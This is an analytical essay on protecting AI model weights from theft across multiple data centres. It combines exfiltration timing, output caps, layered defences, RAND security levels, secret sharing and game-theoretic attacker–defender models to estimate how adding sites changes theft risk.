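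Until now a breached site has meant stolen weights, but a thief who breaks in over the network still has to move a very large file out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) lists the size of the weights as one of the defender's main advantages. A theft that takes days or weeks gives the operator's staff a chance to intervene, and one that takes months or years may yield a model that is no longer worth having. The fastest kind of theft is over before anyone can react. In the paper's example, 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights, which add up to a full copy.

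Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, give a simple timing model. The number of days needed, T, is the amount of data divided by the amount the thief can move each day. If the operator has a fixed chance d of noticing on any given day, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability

(1 − d)^T

They count the theft as a failure if the operator notices it before the transfer is complete, because they assume part of a model is worth far less than all of it.

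Suppose one breached site can leak a hundredth of the weights per day, so stealing all of them takes 100 site-days. Suppose also that d is 1%.

| How the thief moves the weights | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|
| one site for 100 days | 37% |
| ten sites for ten days, with a 1% daily chance of detection for the whole fleet | 90% |
| ten sites for ten days, with a separate 1% daily chance at each site | 37% |

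Using ten sites always saves the thief time. It also lowers the risk of being caught if one central team watches the fleet and is no more likely to notice ten leaks than one. If each site has an independent chance of noticing, the chance of detection grows as fast as the number of leaks, so spreading out does not lower the thief's risk. Central monitoring can improve detection further by comparing sites. If it has an additional 2% chance each day of spotting the same unusual activity at several sites, the thief's chance of finishing falls to 30%.

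The daily chance of detection matters a great deal, but there is little evidence about it. Brown and colleagues assume 0.1%, a figure they call highly situational. At that rate, a thief completes the theft 90% of the time even from a single site. They also acknowledge that their model doesn't account for the possibility that more activity by the attacker might raise the chance of detection.

A thief can add up the rates of several sites only if all of them are open, and independent breaches rarely open more than one. Attackers breach two or more of the running fleet's ten sites in only 1.6% of years, or 2.0% with an eleventh site that has a 2% annual chance of breach, and the breaches would also have to overlap in time. The danger comes mainly from a weakness that opens many sites at once.

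### Limits on output

Operators can make the transfer take longer by capping how much data leaves the buildings where the weights are. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published with Claude Opus 4, describes early controls of this kind. The company expects eventually to set limits low enough that stealing the weights before anyone notices would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. Ryan Greenblatt made a detailed case for the idea earlier, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024). He put the chance that such limits could cheaply force thieves to enter the building at about 25%, and the chance that they would at least be a useful line of defense at about 60%.

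A limit on outbound data can't be lower than the traffic that customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 blog post, uses rough figures of 1 terabyte for a leading model's weights and 1 terabyte per day for a large developer's text output. With a cap at that level, a thief with full control could take all the weights in about a day. A commenter on the post suggests 1 to 10 terabytes of output per day from each data center and 1 to 10 terabytes for the weights, so the ratio of weights to daily output may be no better in practice.

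Dividing the traffic among sites slows a thief who has breached only one of them. If ten sites each send a tenth of the terabyte and are capped at that amount, a thief who controls one site needs at least ten days, while a thief who controls all ten still needs only one. If an eleventh site takes over part of the same traffic, the operator can lower every site's cap, and a thief who controls one site then needs eleven days.

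This gives a new site a way to reduce the risk of theft over the network. With eleven sites instead of ten, the chance that attackers get in somewhere is about a tenth higher, but each transfer has to stay hidden for one more day. Multiplying the two effects, the fleet's risk changes by a factor of roughly

11/10 × (1 − d)

The risk falls if d is above one in eleven, or about 9% a day. If d is 1%, the running fleet's risk rises from 16.7% to 18.0%. If d is 10%, the risk falls from 6.8% to 6.7%.

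A thief who took a site's whole allowance would leave its customers without answers, and someone would notice. Greenblatt argues that an attacker could hardly use a large share of the output. If the thief can use a tenth of the allowance, a theft from one site takes 100 days with ten sites and 110 with eleven, and the break-even chance of detection falls to just under 1% a day. Splitting the same traffic over more sites helps, roughly, when a theft from one site would take longer than the operator takes on average to notice it. At the 0.1% a day that Brown and colleagues assume, noticing takes about a thousand days, so the eleventh site still adds risk.

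The benefit also disappears if the new site brings its own customers. The other sites then keep their old caps, so a theft from one of them takes as long as before, and a thief who has compromised every site finishes in about 22 hours instead of 24.

Caps on individual sites therefore protect mainly against a thief who controls one site. The operator also needs a cap on the fleet's total output, which stays in force however many sites a thief controls. Both caps are necessary because, with only a fleet-wide cap, one breached site could use the whole fleet's allowance.

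The fleet-wide cap can be lower than the sum of the site caps, because sites are busy at different hours. Suppose each site needs a cap of twice its average traffic to handle its busiest hours, but the fleet's total traffic never exceeds its average by more than 20%. With site caps alone, a thief in control of all ten sites could move the terabyte in 12 hours. A fleet-wide cap of 1.2 terabytes a day would increase that to 20 hours. Alarms are also needed at both levels, because a leak too small to look unusual at any one site may still be noticeable in the fleet's total traffic.

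## Best shot: the strongest defence decides

Under the best-shot rule, only the strongest defence counts, so a fleet's yearly chance of theft would equal the smallest of the pᵢ. For the fleet in the running example, that would be 2%. Adding an eleventh site at 2% or 5% would not change this, but adding one at 0.1% would lower the fleet's chance to 0.1%.

Sites that each hold a full copy don't protect each other this way, because a thief can avoid the best-defended one. Under the series rule, adding the excellent new site raises the fleet's risk slightly, from 18.3% to 18.4%, because it adds a well-guarded copy without protecting the other ten.

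An operator who spent money according to the best-shot rule would leave every site but one unguarded. Varian notes that only one agent contributes in a best-shot system, and a planner would likewise put all the effort into the site that is cheapest to defend. If V is a thousand times c, that site gets 6.9 units and the other nine get nothing. Under the exponential formula, an unguarded site is certain to be breached within the year, so the weights would be stolen.

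The best-shot rule is useful when the thief cannot go around the strongest defence. An operator can arrange this by putting each copy behind several layers of defence, or by splitting the weights so that no single site holds enough to be worth stealing.

### Layers in front of one copy

In Varian's example of a city with several walls, only the highest wall matters if any army that can climb it can also climb the others. Layers of computer security work the same way when anyone who gets through the strongest layer also gets through the rest.

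If the layers fail for unrelated reasons, their failure chances multiply. Write qⱼ for the chance that attackers can get through layer j in a given year. The site's breach chance with m layers is then

p = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ

An attacker's chance of getting through several independent layers of defence is the product of the chances of getting through each one. Multiplying these chances amounts to adding the efforts put into the layers, so independent layers follow the total-effort rule. That rule fits the defences inside one site much better than it fits a fleet of sites.

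A site with two layers of defence that each fail one time in seven has a 1 in 49 chance of being breached, or about 2%, which is the figure used for each site in the example fleet. A third such layer lowers the chance to 1 in 343, or 0.3%. If all ten sites add that layer, the fleet's risk falls from 18.3% to about 2.9%, and an eleventh site built the same way adds 0.28 percentage points instead of 1.6.

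Under the pure maximum, the extra layers would add no protection. Each site's yearly risk would stay at 14.3% with one layer or three, and the ten-site fleet's would be 79%. With three layers at each site, the fleet's yearly risk could therefore be 2.9% or 79%, depending on whether the layers fail separately or together.

Real layers probably fall in between. Suppose each site has a separate 1% yearly chance of an event that opens all three layers at once, such as a bribe to an administrator who holds all the keys. The site's risk is then 1.3% instead of 0.3%, and the fleet's is 12%. A fourth layer that the same administrator can open would reduce the site's risk only to 1.04%, so the operator would do better to take away some of the administrator's keys.

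Splitting effort across several layers does not necessarily protect better than putting it all into one. In the exponential formula, a single layer with 3.91 units of effort protects as well as two independent layers with half as much each, and it is safer if the two are not independent. The reason to use several layers is that any one of them may have an unknown flaw. If each layer has a 5% chance of containing a hole that makes it useless, no amount of effort can bring a single layer's failure rate below 5%. With 3.91 units of effort, a single layer then fails 6.9% of the time, while two independent layers that split the same effort equally fail together 3.4% of the time.

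Layers also help only on the route the thief takes. RAND warns that investing in defences against hackers does not make up for weak defences against physical intruders or bribed staff, or for a less secure copy kept elsewhere. The chances of getting past each layer on a route multiply, but the risks from separate routes combine by the series rule. A site with a 2% risk through the network and a 2% risk from people inside the building has a total risk of 4.0%. Adding a third network layer lowers the total to 2.3%.

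### How many layers RAND asks for

RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, defines five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professionals who attack opportunistically. From level 3 upwards, the recommended measures include multiple independent security layers.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers | Failure chance per layer that keeps a site at 2% |
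|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 | 14% |
| 4 | standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 4 | 38% |
| 5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | 61% |

RAND attaches no probabilities to its levels. The last column applies the multiplication rule to RAND's layer counts, and the results may explain why those counts rise so steeply. Stronger attackers have more zero-days (flaws that the software's maker has not yet found or fixed), so each layer stops them less often. Eight independent layers could keep the chance of a breach at 2% even if the attacker got through each layer more often than not. But it is hard to believe that any site has eight layers with nothing in common.

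The counts also come from expert judgement. RAND calls its lists rough benchmarks rather than a standard, and its experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the measures for level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Appendix B of the study defines independent layers as ones "believed to remain secure even if all other layers are completely undermined". Reviewers should test each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system's security.

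Testing layers separately reveals weaknesses with fewer attacks. If a layer lets one attack in seven through, twenty test attacks have a 95% chance of revealing the problem. If three such layers are tested together, there is a 94% chance that all twenty attacks fail and the testers learn very little.

However, this definition is too weak to justify the multiplication. It rules out a layer that depends on another, such as an alarm that runs on the server it monitors. But two layers that don't depend on each other can still meet the definition while sharing an undiscovered flaw in software they both use. Testing the layers one at a time may not show that they would fail together. Buying them from different suppliers and assigning them to different staff should help, though it is hard to know how much.

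### When guards rely on each other

The people who run the layers can also weaken them. In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) models a team whose members each watch a system for errors. If they all miss an error, they are all punished, and each member weighs that punishment against the effort of staying vigilant. Adding a member makes each of the others less likely to be the only one who would have caught the error, so they relax. Cheng was formalising an argument from Sagan's 2004 article on whether more nuclear security forces produce more nuclear security.

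Let q be the chance that one member misses an error, m the number of members, B the punishment and K(q) the cost of keeping the miss chance down to q. If an error is certain to occur, identical members settle where

q^(m−1) × B = −K′(q)

The left side is what a member gains from a little more vigilance, and the right side is what it costs. Cheng shows that q always rises as the team grows, but the chance that everyone misses the error, q^m, falls only if the absolute value of q·K″(q)/K′(q) is greater than 1. This means that when a member's miss chance falls by 1%, the cost of further vigilance has to rise by more than 1%. If it rises by less, members relax so much that a bigger team misses more errors than a smaller one.

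The exponential formula used for the running fleet is on the boundary, so adding teams doesn't change the site's risk. Suppose that each team is responsible for one layer and would lose 50c from a theft. A team working alone stops adding effort when its layer's chance of failure reaches 2%. With two teams, each stops at 14%, and with three, each stops at 27%, but the site's risk stays at 2%.

Extra guards do help if the effort needed for vigilance rises more steeply. With K(q) = 1/q − 1 and a punishment of 1,000, the chance of a missed error falls from 3.2% with one guard to 1% with two. It would fall to 0.1% if both were as careful as the single guard.

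Cheng offers a short theoretical model without data, and its result depends on punishing people only when everybody fails. RAND's rule about testing suggests a remedy, although RAND presents it as part of its definition of layers and not as an incentive. If a team loses 7c whenever its own layer fails a test, it stops improving that layer when the chance of failure reaches one in seven, however many other layers there are.

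### What has changed since 2024

In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve level 5. Thiergart (2025) informally estimated in *Security*, a talk given that May, that most leading AI companies were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with the most advanced perhaps doing some of level 4. She listed as an open question whether a company could serve a model at level 5.

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which wants to make level 5 possible. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it works with more than 50 participants, including AI companies, data center operators and chip providers. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Work on the lower levels continues too. The agenda of a July workshop held by NIST (2026), the US standards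 agency, lists a talk on a RAND standard for level 3.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes how a data center could serve models at level 5. Its design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. This design may answer Thiergart's question, but it is still some way from a working data center with paying customers.

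Confidential computing has probably changed more than any other individual layer. It uses hardware that keeps data in use encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so somebody who controls the rest of the server cannot read it. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it mattered, but in mid-2024 they considered it not yet ready for production. RAND's level 4 requires hardware that creates the key to the weights and never releases it, runs only audited code, outputs nothing except the model's answers, and resists physical attacks. The versions for GPUs, the graphics chips that run most AI models, had no physical protection at the time.

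Slowdown is no longer much of an obstacle to confidential computing. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies, reports that confidential computing on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs slows most language-model queries by less than 7%, and large models by almost nothing. Most of the remaining delay comes from encrypted transfers between the GPU and the main processor. Newer hardware also protects more of the system. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among the 72 GPUs and 36 main processors in a rack, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the platform is now in production.

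The layer's strength is less certain. Zhou and colleagues list known weaknesses, including side channels, which let an attacker infer secrets from clues such as timing. In 2025, researchers also published attacks that let someone with physical access to a machine extract secrets that its confidential-computing hardware was supposed to protect.

Confidential computing is therefore probably stronger against a thief who has taken over a server remotely than against a technician standing next to it. If it failed one time in seven, independently of the other layers, it could be the third layer that takes the running fleet to 2.9%, but only for the routes it covers. Many sites are likely to use the same chips, so one flaw could defeat this layer everywhere.

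### Splitting the weights

The other way to apply best shot is to make one breach insufficient. Secret sharing, a technique that Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a secret into n shares so that any k of them can rebuild it and fewer than k reveal nothing. If each location holds one share, a thief has to breach k locations. With independent breaches and the same breach chance p everywhere, the yearly chance of theft is

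R = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n−j), added up from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j locations out of n.

When k = 1, this is the series rule. When k = n, the weights are safe as long as one location holds, which is the best-shot case. If breaches are independent, the risk is p^n, the same as under the sum of efforts. If any attacker who can breach the strongest location can also breach all the others, the risk equals the chance that the strongest location is breached.

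| Locations that a thief must breach | Ten locations at 2% | Eleven locations at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 19.9% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 0.12% |
| all | 1 in 10¹⁷ | 50 times lower |

Requiring two breaches instead of one cuts the fleet's risk by a factor of eleven. An eleventh location still adds risk if k stays the same, about 0.3 percentage points when k is 2. This increase is smaller in percentage points than under the series rule but larger in proportion, about a fifth instead of a tenth. An attacker can pair each new location with any of the old ones, so the number of useful combinations grows faster than the fleet. The operator can avoid this by raising k along with n. Requiring three breaches out of eleven locations, instead of two out of ten, lowers the risk from 1.6% to 0.12%.

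A higher k makes outages more likely, because k locations must be working before anyone can use the model. If each is down on 2% of days, a scheme that needs all ten would be out of service on 18.3% of days. A scheme that needs five of ten would have a yearly chance of theft of about one in a million and an even smaller daily chance of an outage. Most of the real risk would then come from anything that could open several locations together, rather than from independent breaches.

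The yearly figures also assume that a thief starts with no shares each year. If the shares never change, a thief can steal one now and another three years later. When any two of ten shares are enough, the chance of losing the weights over five years is 25%, compared with about 8% if stolen shares expired at the end of each year. The operator therefore has to replace the shares regularly and destroy the old ones.

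### Serving a model from its parts

Storing shares is easy, but serving customers requires computing with the weights. A location that collects enough shares to rebuild the weights holds a usable copy again. The locations can instead compute on the shares without combining them, but this is extremely slow. Zhou and colleagues report that PUMA, the first such system tested on a model with 7 billion parameters (individual weights), took about five minutes per token. Most experiments use much smaller models.

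Calculations of this kind get slower with more locations and with greater distance between them. *Federated Inference* (2026) finds that they are far slower than ordinary ones even with no network between the parties, and that they slow down further as parties are added. An eleventh location would therefore make every answer slower. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tests groups of 11 to 63 parties, about the size of a fleet, but on 11 servers with simulated network delays. *FuseFSS* (2026), which divides the calculation between two servers, assumes a delay of only 4 milliseconds in its long-distance projection, much shorter than the delay between continents.

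A simpler option is to cut the model into consecutive pieces and keep each piece, unencrypted, in a different place. Each location does its part of the calculation and passes the result on. The delay is still a problem, because a model has to finish one token before it starts the next. If ten locations are 20 milliseconds apart, each token spends 200 milliseconds in transit, which limits a reply to five tokens a second. Petals, a system that spreads a model over many participants' computers, reached six tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Cunningham (2026) tried to reduce the number of trips by guessing several tokens ahead, but averaged only 1.2 to 1.3 tokens per step.

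Splitting the model into two pieces would be more practical, because with the same distance between them it could generate up to 25 tokens a second. If five locations held the first half of the model and five held the second, a thief would need to steal both halves, and the chance of that is 0.9% a year. An eleventh location with either half would raise the chance to 1.1%.

But half a model, unlike a secret share, reveals something. RAND warns that thieves might get dangerous capabilities from as little as a quarter of the weights, because many models consist partly of separate "experts" that can be useful without the rest. How much a thief gains from one piece therefore depends on where the operator splits the model.

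*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) addresses the thief who collects a model's pieces one by one. At regular intervals, the method multiplies the weights at the end of one piece by a random matrix and those at the start of the next by its inverse. The two cancel out, so the whole model works as before, but pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. As a result, the thief's chance of collecting a complete model grows in proportion to time, rather than to time raised to the power of the number of pieces.

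In tests by Long and colleagues, a change every 30 seconds slowed the model by about 3%. Repairing a model assembled from mismatched pieces took at least 60% of the computing needed to train it from scratch. These results are promising for a defence that slows the model so little, but the models had at most about a billion parameters and ran on a single machine. The method also assumes that most participants are honest. They developed it as an alternative to cryptographic secret sharing, whose overhead they call prohibitive at scale.

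For now, secret sharing is more useful for keys than for working models. An operator can encrypt a backup and divide the key among several people or places, so that no single share is enough to decrypt the backup. But a site that serves customers needs the decrypted weights for as long as it runs, so a thief who breaches it needs no other share, and k is back to 1.

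## Attackers who choose which site to strike

The models so far give each site a fixed chance of being breached, whatever happens at the other sites. But real thieves can compare sites. If an operator strengthens one site, thieves can try another, and if the operator adds a weak one, thieves may go there first. The risk that an eleventh site adds therefore depends partly on how thieves respond to it.

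### Varian's attacker and defender

Varian ends his chapter with a short sketch of a contest between one defender and one attacker. The defender makes effort x at a cost of c per unit and gains v if the system works. The attacker makes effort y at a cost of d per unit and gains w if it fails. The chance that the system works, P, depends only on the difference x − y, and each side has a maximum effort. The two sides maximize

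- defender: v·P(x − y) − c·x
- attacker: w·(1 − P(x − y)) − d·y

Varian finds two possible equilibria, and each side's ratio of cost to benefit decides between them:

- If c/v < d/w, the attacker gives up (y = 0), and the defender does just enough to keep the attacker away, stopping where P′(x) = c/v.
- If c/v > d/w, the defender makes the maximum effort, and the attacker pushes until P′(x − y) = d/w.

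In a fleet under the minimum rule, one more unit of protection costs the defender nc, because every site needs it, while the attacker has to overcome only one site. The defender's ratio is therefore nc/V. If V is 1,000 times c, an operator with ten sites wins Varian's comparison against any attacker whose prize is worth less than 100 units of the attacker's effort. With eleven sites, the limit falls to about 91.

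The comparison is less reliable than it looks. Varian assumes that each unit of net effort protects less than the one before. This gives the defender diminishing returns but the attacker increasing ones, since each unit of attack strips away more protection than the last. The condition he uses to find the attacker's best effort therefore finds the worst one, and an attacker does best by making either no effort or a large one. (His printed formula for the attacker's response also has a sign reversed.)

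Suppose a single site has a breach chance of exp(−(x − y)), reaching certainty when the attacker matches the defender's effort. A defender with v = 50c chooses an effort of 3.91, which leaves a 2% chance of a breach. If the attacker's prize is worth ten units of effort, a one-unit attack isn't worthwhile, because it raises the chance of success only from 2% to 5.4%. But 3.91 units make success certain, which is well worth the effort. Under Varian's comparison, this attacker would give up. Unless something caps the attacker's effort, the large attack is worthwhile for any prize above about four units.

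In the second equilibrium, the defender's last unit of effort is worth v·d/w, which is less than its cost, so the defender would do better with less effort. When a large attack is profitable, there may be no pair of fixed efforts that both sides would keep, so the later models in this section have both sides choose at random.

### A limited number of attempts

A simpler way to let the attacker choose is to limit the number of attempts. Suppose an attacker can try k different sites in a year, and pᵢ is the chance that an attempt at site i succeeds. An attacker who can see how well each site is guarded takes the weakest first, so only the k worst sites matter:

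R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ), with the sites ranked from worst to best

| Attempts | Ten sites at 2% | Plus an eleventh at 2% | Plus an eleventh at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 12.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 18.3% | 20.8% |
| every site | 18.3% | 19.9% | 22.4% |

The first row is the minimum rule and the last is the series rule. With three attempts, adding an eleventh site as secure as the others doesn't change the risk, because the attacker still makes three attempts at 2% each. An eleventh site at 5% replaces one of those targets and raises the risk by 2.9 percentage points. Three attempts at sites chosen at random from the same eleven succeeded 6.7% of the time, so being able to identify the weakest site raises the attacker's chance of success by about two percentage points.

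If the attacker has too few attempts to strike every site, a new site adds risk only to the extent that it is weaker than the site it replaces as a target. An operator who expects few attempts should therefore care much more about the security of a new site than about the size of the fleet.

Limited attempts also change which improvements are worth making. If the operator halves the breach chance at seven of the ten sites, an attacker with three attempts goes to the other three, and the risk stays at 5.9%. The risk starts to fall only when the operator improves an eighth site. A decoy building that looks weak but holds no weights could help more, because it would use up one of the three attempts and lower the risk to 4.0%.

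These figures assume that the attacker tries each site only once. If repeated attempts at a site were independent, an attacker with three attempts would make them all at the 5% site and succeed 14.3% of the time. Whether attempts are independent depends on why they fail. A bribe that one guard refuses might work on another, but a method that fails against a site's network today will probably fail again tomorrow.

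Attackers also choose how many targets to strike and how hard. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) surveys models of these choices.

### Colonel Blotto

The oldest of these models is the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921. Two players divide fixed budgets among a set of battlefields without seeing each other's choice. Whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it, and each player wants to win as many as possible. Borel solved the case of three equal battlefields and equal budgets. Gross and Wagner solved the two-battlefield case in 1950 and gave the game its usual name. Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal budgets and three or more equal battlefields in 2006.

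In Roberson's solution, the weaker player picks some of the n battlefields at random and spends its budget only on those, while the stronger player spends a random amount on every battlefield. If the weaker player's budget is more than 2/n of the stronger player's, its average share of battlefields won is half the ratio of its budget to the stronger player's. An attacker with half the defender's budget would therefore win a quarter of the battlefields on average, whether there are ten or eleven.

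For a fleet, that quarter would be 2.5 sites out of ten, which is the wrong measure when a single breach loses the weights.

In this game, a player with at least n times the opponent's budget can match that whole budget at each of n sites and lose none of them. An operator with exactly ten times the attacker's budget can hold ten sites this way, but not eleven. Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson (2010), in *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality*, study a version in which the players can first add battlefields. Extra battlefields spread the stronger side's budget more thinly, and a fleet operator who opens sites may be doing the same to its own.

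### When the defender must hold every site

For model weights, the relevant game is one in which the defender has to win at every site and the attacker has to win at only one. The results depend on the rule that decides who wins each site. Under the lottery rule, each side's chance of winning a site equals its share of the total effort there. Under the auction rule, the side that puts in more effort always wins.

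The ratio r is the defender's stake divided by the attacker's prize, with each measured by the effort its owner could buy with it. In the notation used for Varian's model, r = (V/c)/(w/d).

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, solve the lottery version. If r is at least n − 1, both sides spread their effort evenly over all the sites, and neither needs to randomise. The defender holds each site with probability r/(1 + r), so the chance of theft is

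R = 1 − (r/(1 + r))ⁿ

The series rule applies again, but here the contest between attacker and defender determines the breach chance at each site. For the fleet in the running example, a 2% breach chance corresponds to a defender's stake 49 times the attacker's prize. When an eleventh site opens, both sides cut their effort per site by 2%, so each site's breach chance stays at 2% and the theft risk rises from 18.3% to 19.9%. The defender's total spending rises by about 8%. The model therefore predicts the fixed breach chances that the series rule assumes, which had seemed to be its weak point.

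The defender's expected gain falls to zero at r = n − 1, the same limit that Hausken's formula gave earlier. With more sites than that, Clark and Konrad find that the defender gains nothing on average, even with an advantage at every site, and sometimes surrenders without any effort. If the stake is 49 times the prize, this happens above fifty sites.

Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, solve the auction version and get very different behaviour. The attacker never strikes more than one site. The defender can protect every site at the same level, but draws that level at random. The chance of theft, which follows from their equilibrium, is

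- n/(2r) if r is at least n
- 1 − r/(2n) if r is less than n

| Sites, with a stake 49 times the prize | Lottery rule | Auction rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.3% | 10.2% |
| 11 | 19.9% | 11.2% |
| 25 | 39.7% | 25.5% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 51.0% |

Under both rules, theft becomes more likely with every added site. Under the auction rule, each new site adds the same amount to the probability of theft, about one percentage point here, until the fleet has 49 sites.

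Under the auction rule, both sides randomise because an opponent can exploit any predictable choice. If the defender always used the same level of effort, the attacker could slightly exceed it and be certain to win, provided the prize was worth the effort. If the attacker always struck the same site, the defender could guard only that one. Under the lottery rule, slightly more effort only slightly improves the odds, so being predictable does much less harm.

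The attacker strikes just one site because a second strike would add little. When all the sites have the same level of protection, an attack that fails at one would fail at any other unless it were stronger, so only the strongest attack matters. The levels don't have to match exactly, since the chance of theft is the same in another of Kovenock and Roberson's equilibria, where the defender draws each site's level separately.

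The random level of defence makes more sense as the attacker's uncertainty, since no operator rebuilds its defences at random every year. The attacker knows roughly how strong a site's defences might be, but not how strong they are, and can waste a large operation on a site that was stronger than it looked.

Kovenock and Roberson also allow groups of targets in which the attacker must defeat every target, such as layers in front of one copy. If each site has m such layers, n in the formulas becomes n/m. Two layers at each of ten sites would cut the theft risk from 10.2% to 5.1%. Independent layers with fixed failure chances gave much larger gains, but in this contest the defender guards only one layer at a time, chosen at random. The attacker has to overcome all of them because it can't tell which one is guarded.

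*The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* tested both versions in an experiment with human participants. Under the auction rule, attackers struck a single random target more than 80% of the time, as the theory predicts. Under the lottery rule they did so almost 45% of the time, although the theory predicts that they will spread their forces evenly. If thieves behave like the participants, they will concentrate their attacks more than Clark and Konrad's model predicts, though an experiment is weak evidence about intelligence agencies.

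### Fixed budgets and saving up

*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, the 2026 review by Paarporn and Marden, gives the corresponding result for sides with fixed budgets, X for the defender and Y for the attacker. The defender keeps the weights with probability

- 1 − nY/(2X) if X is at least nY
- X/(2nY) if X is less than nY

This has the same form as Kovenock and Roberson's result, with the ratio of budgets in place of r. Having n sites to defend in effect multiplies the attacker's budget by n, so the defender has to increase its own budget in proportion to the number of sites to keep the risk constant. If the defender's budget stays fixed, adding an eleventh site raises the theft risk from 18.3% to 20.1%. Under the exponential formula, spreading the running fleet's effort over eleven sites gave a risk of about 27%, so the increase in risk from spreading a budget over more sites depends heavily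 on how effort turns into protection.

The budgets in this version have to hold only on average, a relaxation called General Lotto that makes the mathematics easier but here also changes the result. Suppose a defender has ten sites and exactly ten times the attacker's budget. If the attacker can never exceed its budget, the defender can match it at every site and the weights are safe. If the budget holds only on average, the attacker still strikes one site at random, but with a force anywhere from zero to twice its average budget. The defender can no longer be sure of matching that force, and the attacker steals the weights half the time. A government that can save up for one operation seems closer to the second case, so the defender's tenfold advantage is less reassuring.

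### Learning from attacks

In all these contests both sides know what an attack would cost, but real defenders often don't know which weakness a thief will use next. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender who finds out over several rounds. The defender protects one asset against n possible threats and can block each threat by paying for the matching defence. Attackers target the weakest link still open, and each attack shows the defender where to spend next.

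Waiting for an attack before adding a defence can be rational in this model. Suppose there are ten possible routes into a system and blocking each costs one unit. Attackers will only ever use three of them, but the defender doesn't know which. Blocking all ten costs 10 units. Waiting costs three losses plus three defences, which is cheaper if each loss is below about 2.3 units. If adding a defence later costs 50% more, the limit falls to about 1.8 units. A defender who already knew the three routes would block them at the start for 3 units. Böhme and Moore likewise find that the best strategy depends on what the defender knows about future attacks and on the sunk costs of upgrading after one.

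"The Iterated Weakest Link" uses its model to explain why a defender might rationally underinvest in security even when good defences are available and don't depend on anyone else's choices. Its two case studies are payment cards and computers that criminals take over for use in online crime. In both, a defender can survive many small losses and learn from them.

If an attacker steals the model weights, the owner learns which site was weakest too late to protect them. Waiting for attacks to reveal weak sites therefore makes sense only for incidents that stop short of the weights, such as a stolen badge or an intrusion into an office network. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds an earlier stage to the model, in which spending on secure software engineering reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs before anyone attacks. For a fleet, that stage would include testing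 a new site before the weights arrive, and the owner has to do most of the learning about weak sites then.

### What attackers can see

The limited-attempts model assumes that thieves can rank the sites, while the auction contest assumes that they can't see how much protection they face. In practice, thieves can probably see some of a site's protection but not all of it. They can find out where a data center is and who runs it, and can scan the services it exposes to the internet, but it is harder for them to learn from outside how carefully the night shift checks badges.

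Defences can protect less when the attacker can see them. Paarporn and Marden compare resources the defender commits publicly in advance with resources it allocates secretly, in a contest where the defender wants to hold as much value as possible. A defender with twice the attacker's budget keeps half the value if it commits everything publicly and three quarters if it keeps its allocation secret.

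That result depends on an attacker who will spend its budget whatever it sees. If the attacker can keep the money by not attacking, visible defences look better. Suppose the attacker in Kovenock and Roberson's contest could see every site's defences before deciding. An operator with r above n could then protect each site just enough that a successful attack would cost as much as the prize, and nobody would attack. With ten sites and a stake 49 times the prize, this costs 20.4% of the stake. With hidden defences, the operator spends half that on average and expects to lose an equal amount to theft, so it is equally well off. Most owners of something irreplaceable would presumably prefer spending the full amount on protection.

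An eleventh site would raise the total cost by 2.0% of the stake. It would also have to meet the full standard, because a visibly weaker site would attract an attacker whom the other ten had deterred.

### When a failed attempt raises the alarm

Until now a thief who failed at one site could try the next as if nothing had happened. Suppose instead that the operator notices each failed attempt with probability s, warns every site, and ends that attacker's chances for the year. (This is separate from noticing a transfer of the weights after a successful break-in.) If the attacker would otherwise try every site, the risks are:

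| Chance of noticing a failed attempt | Ten sites at 2% | Plus an eleventh at 2% | Plus an eleventh at 5%, struck first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.3% | 19.9% | 22.4% |
| 10% | 12.1% | 12.7% | 15.4% |
| 50% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 6.9% |
| 100% | 2% | 2% | 5% |

When failed attempts can warn the operator, the fleet moves from the series rule back toward the minimum rule. If the operator notices half of all failed attempts, few attackers get as far as a third site, so an eleventh site as secure as the other ten adds almost nothing to the risk of theft. A less secure site still adds to the risk, because a thief who expects to be noticed tries the easiest site first.

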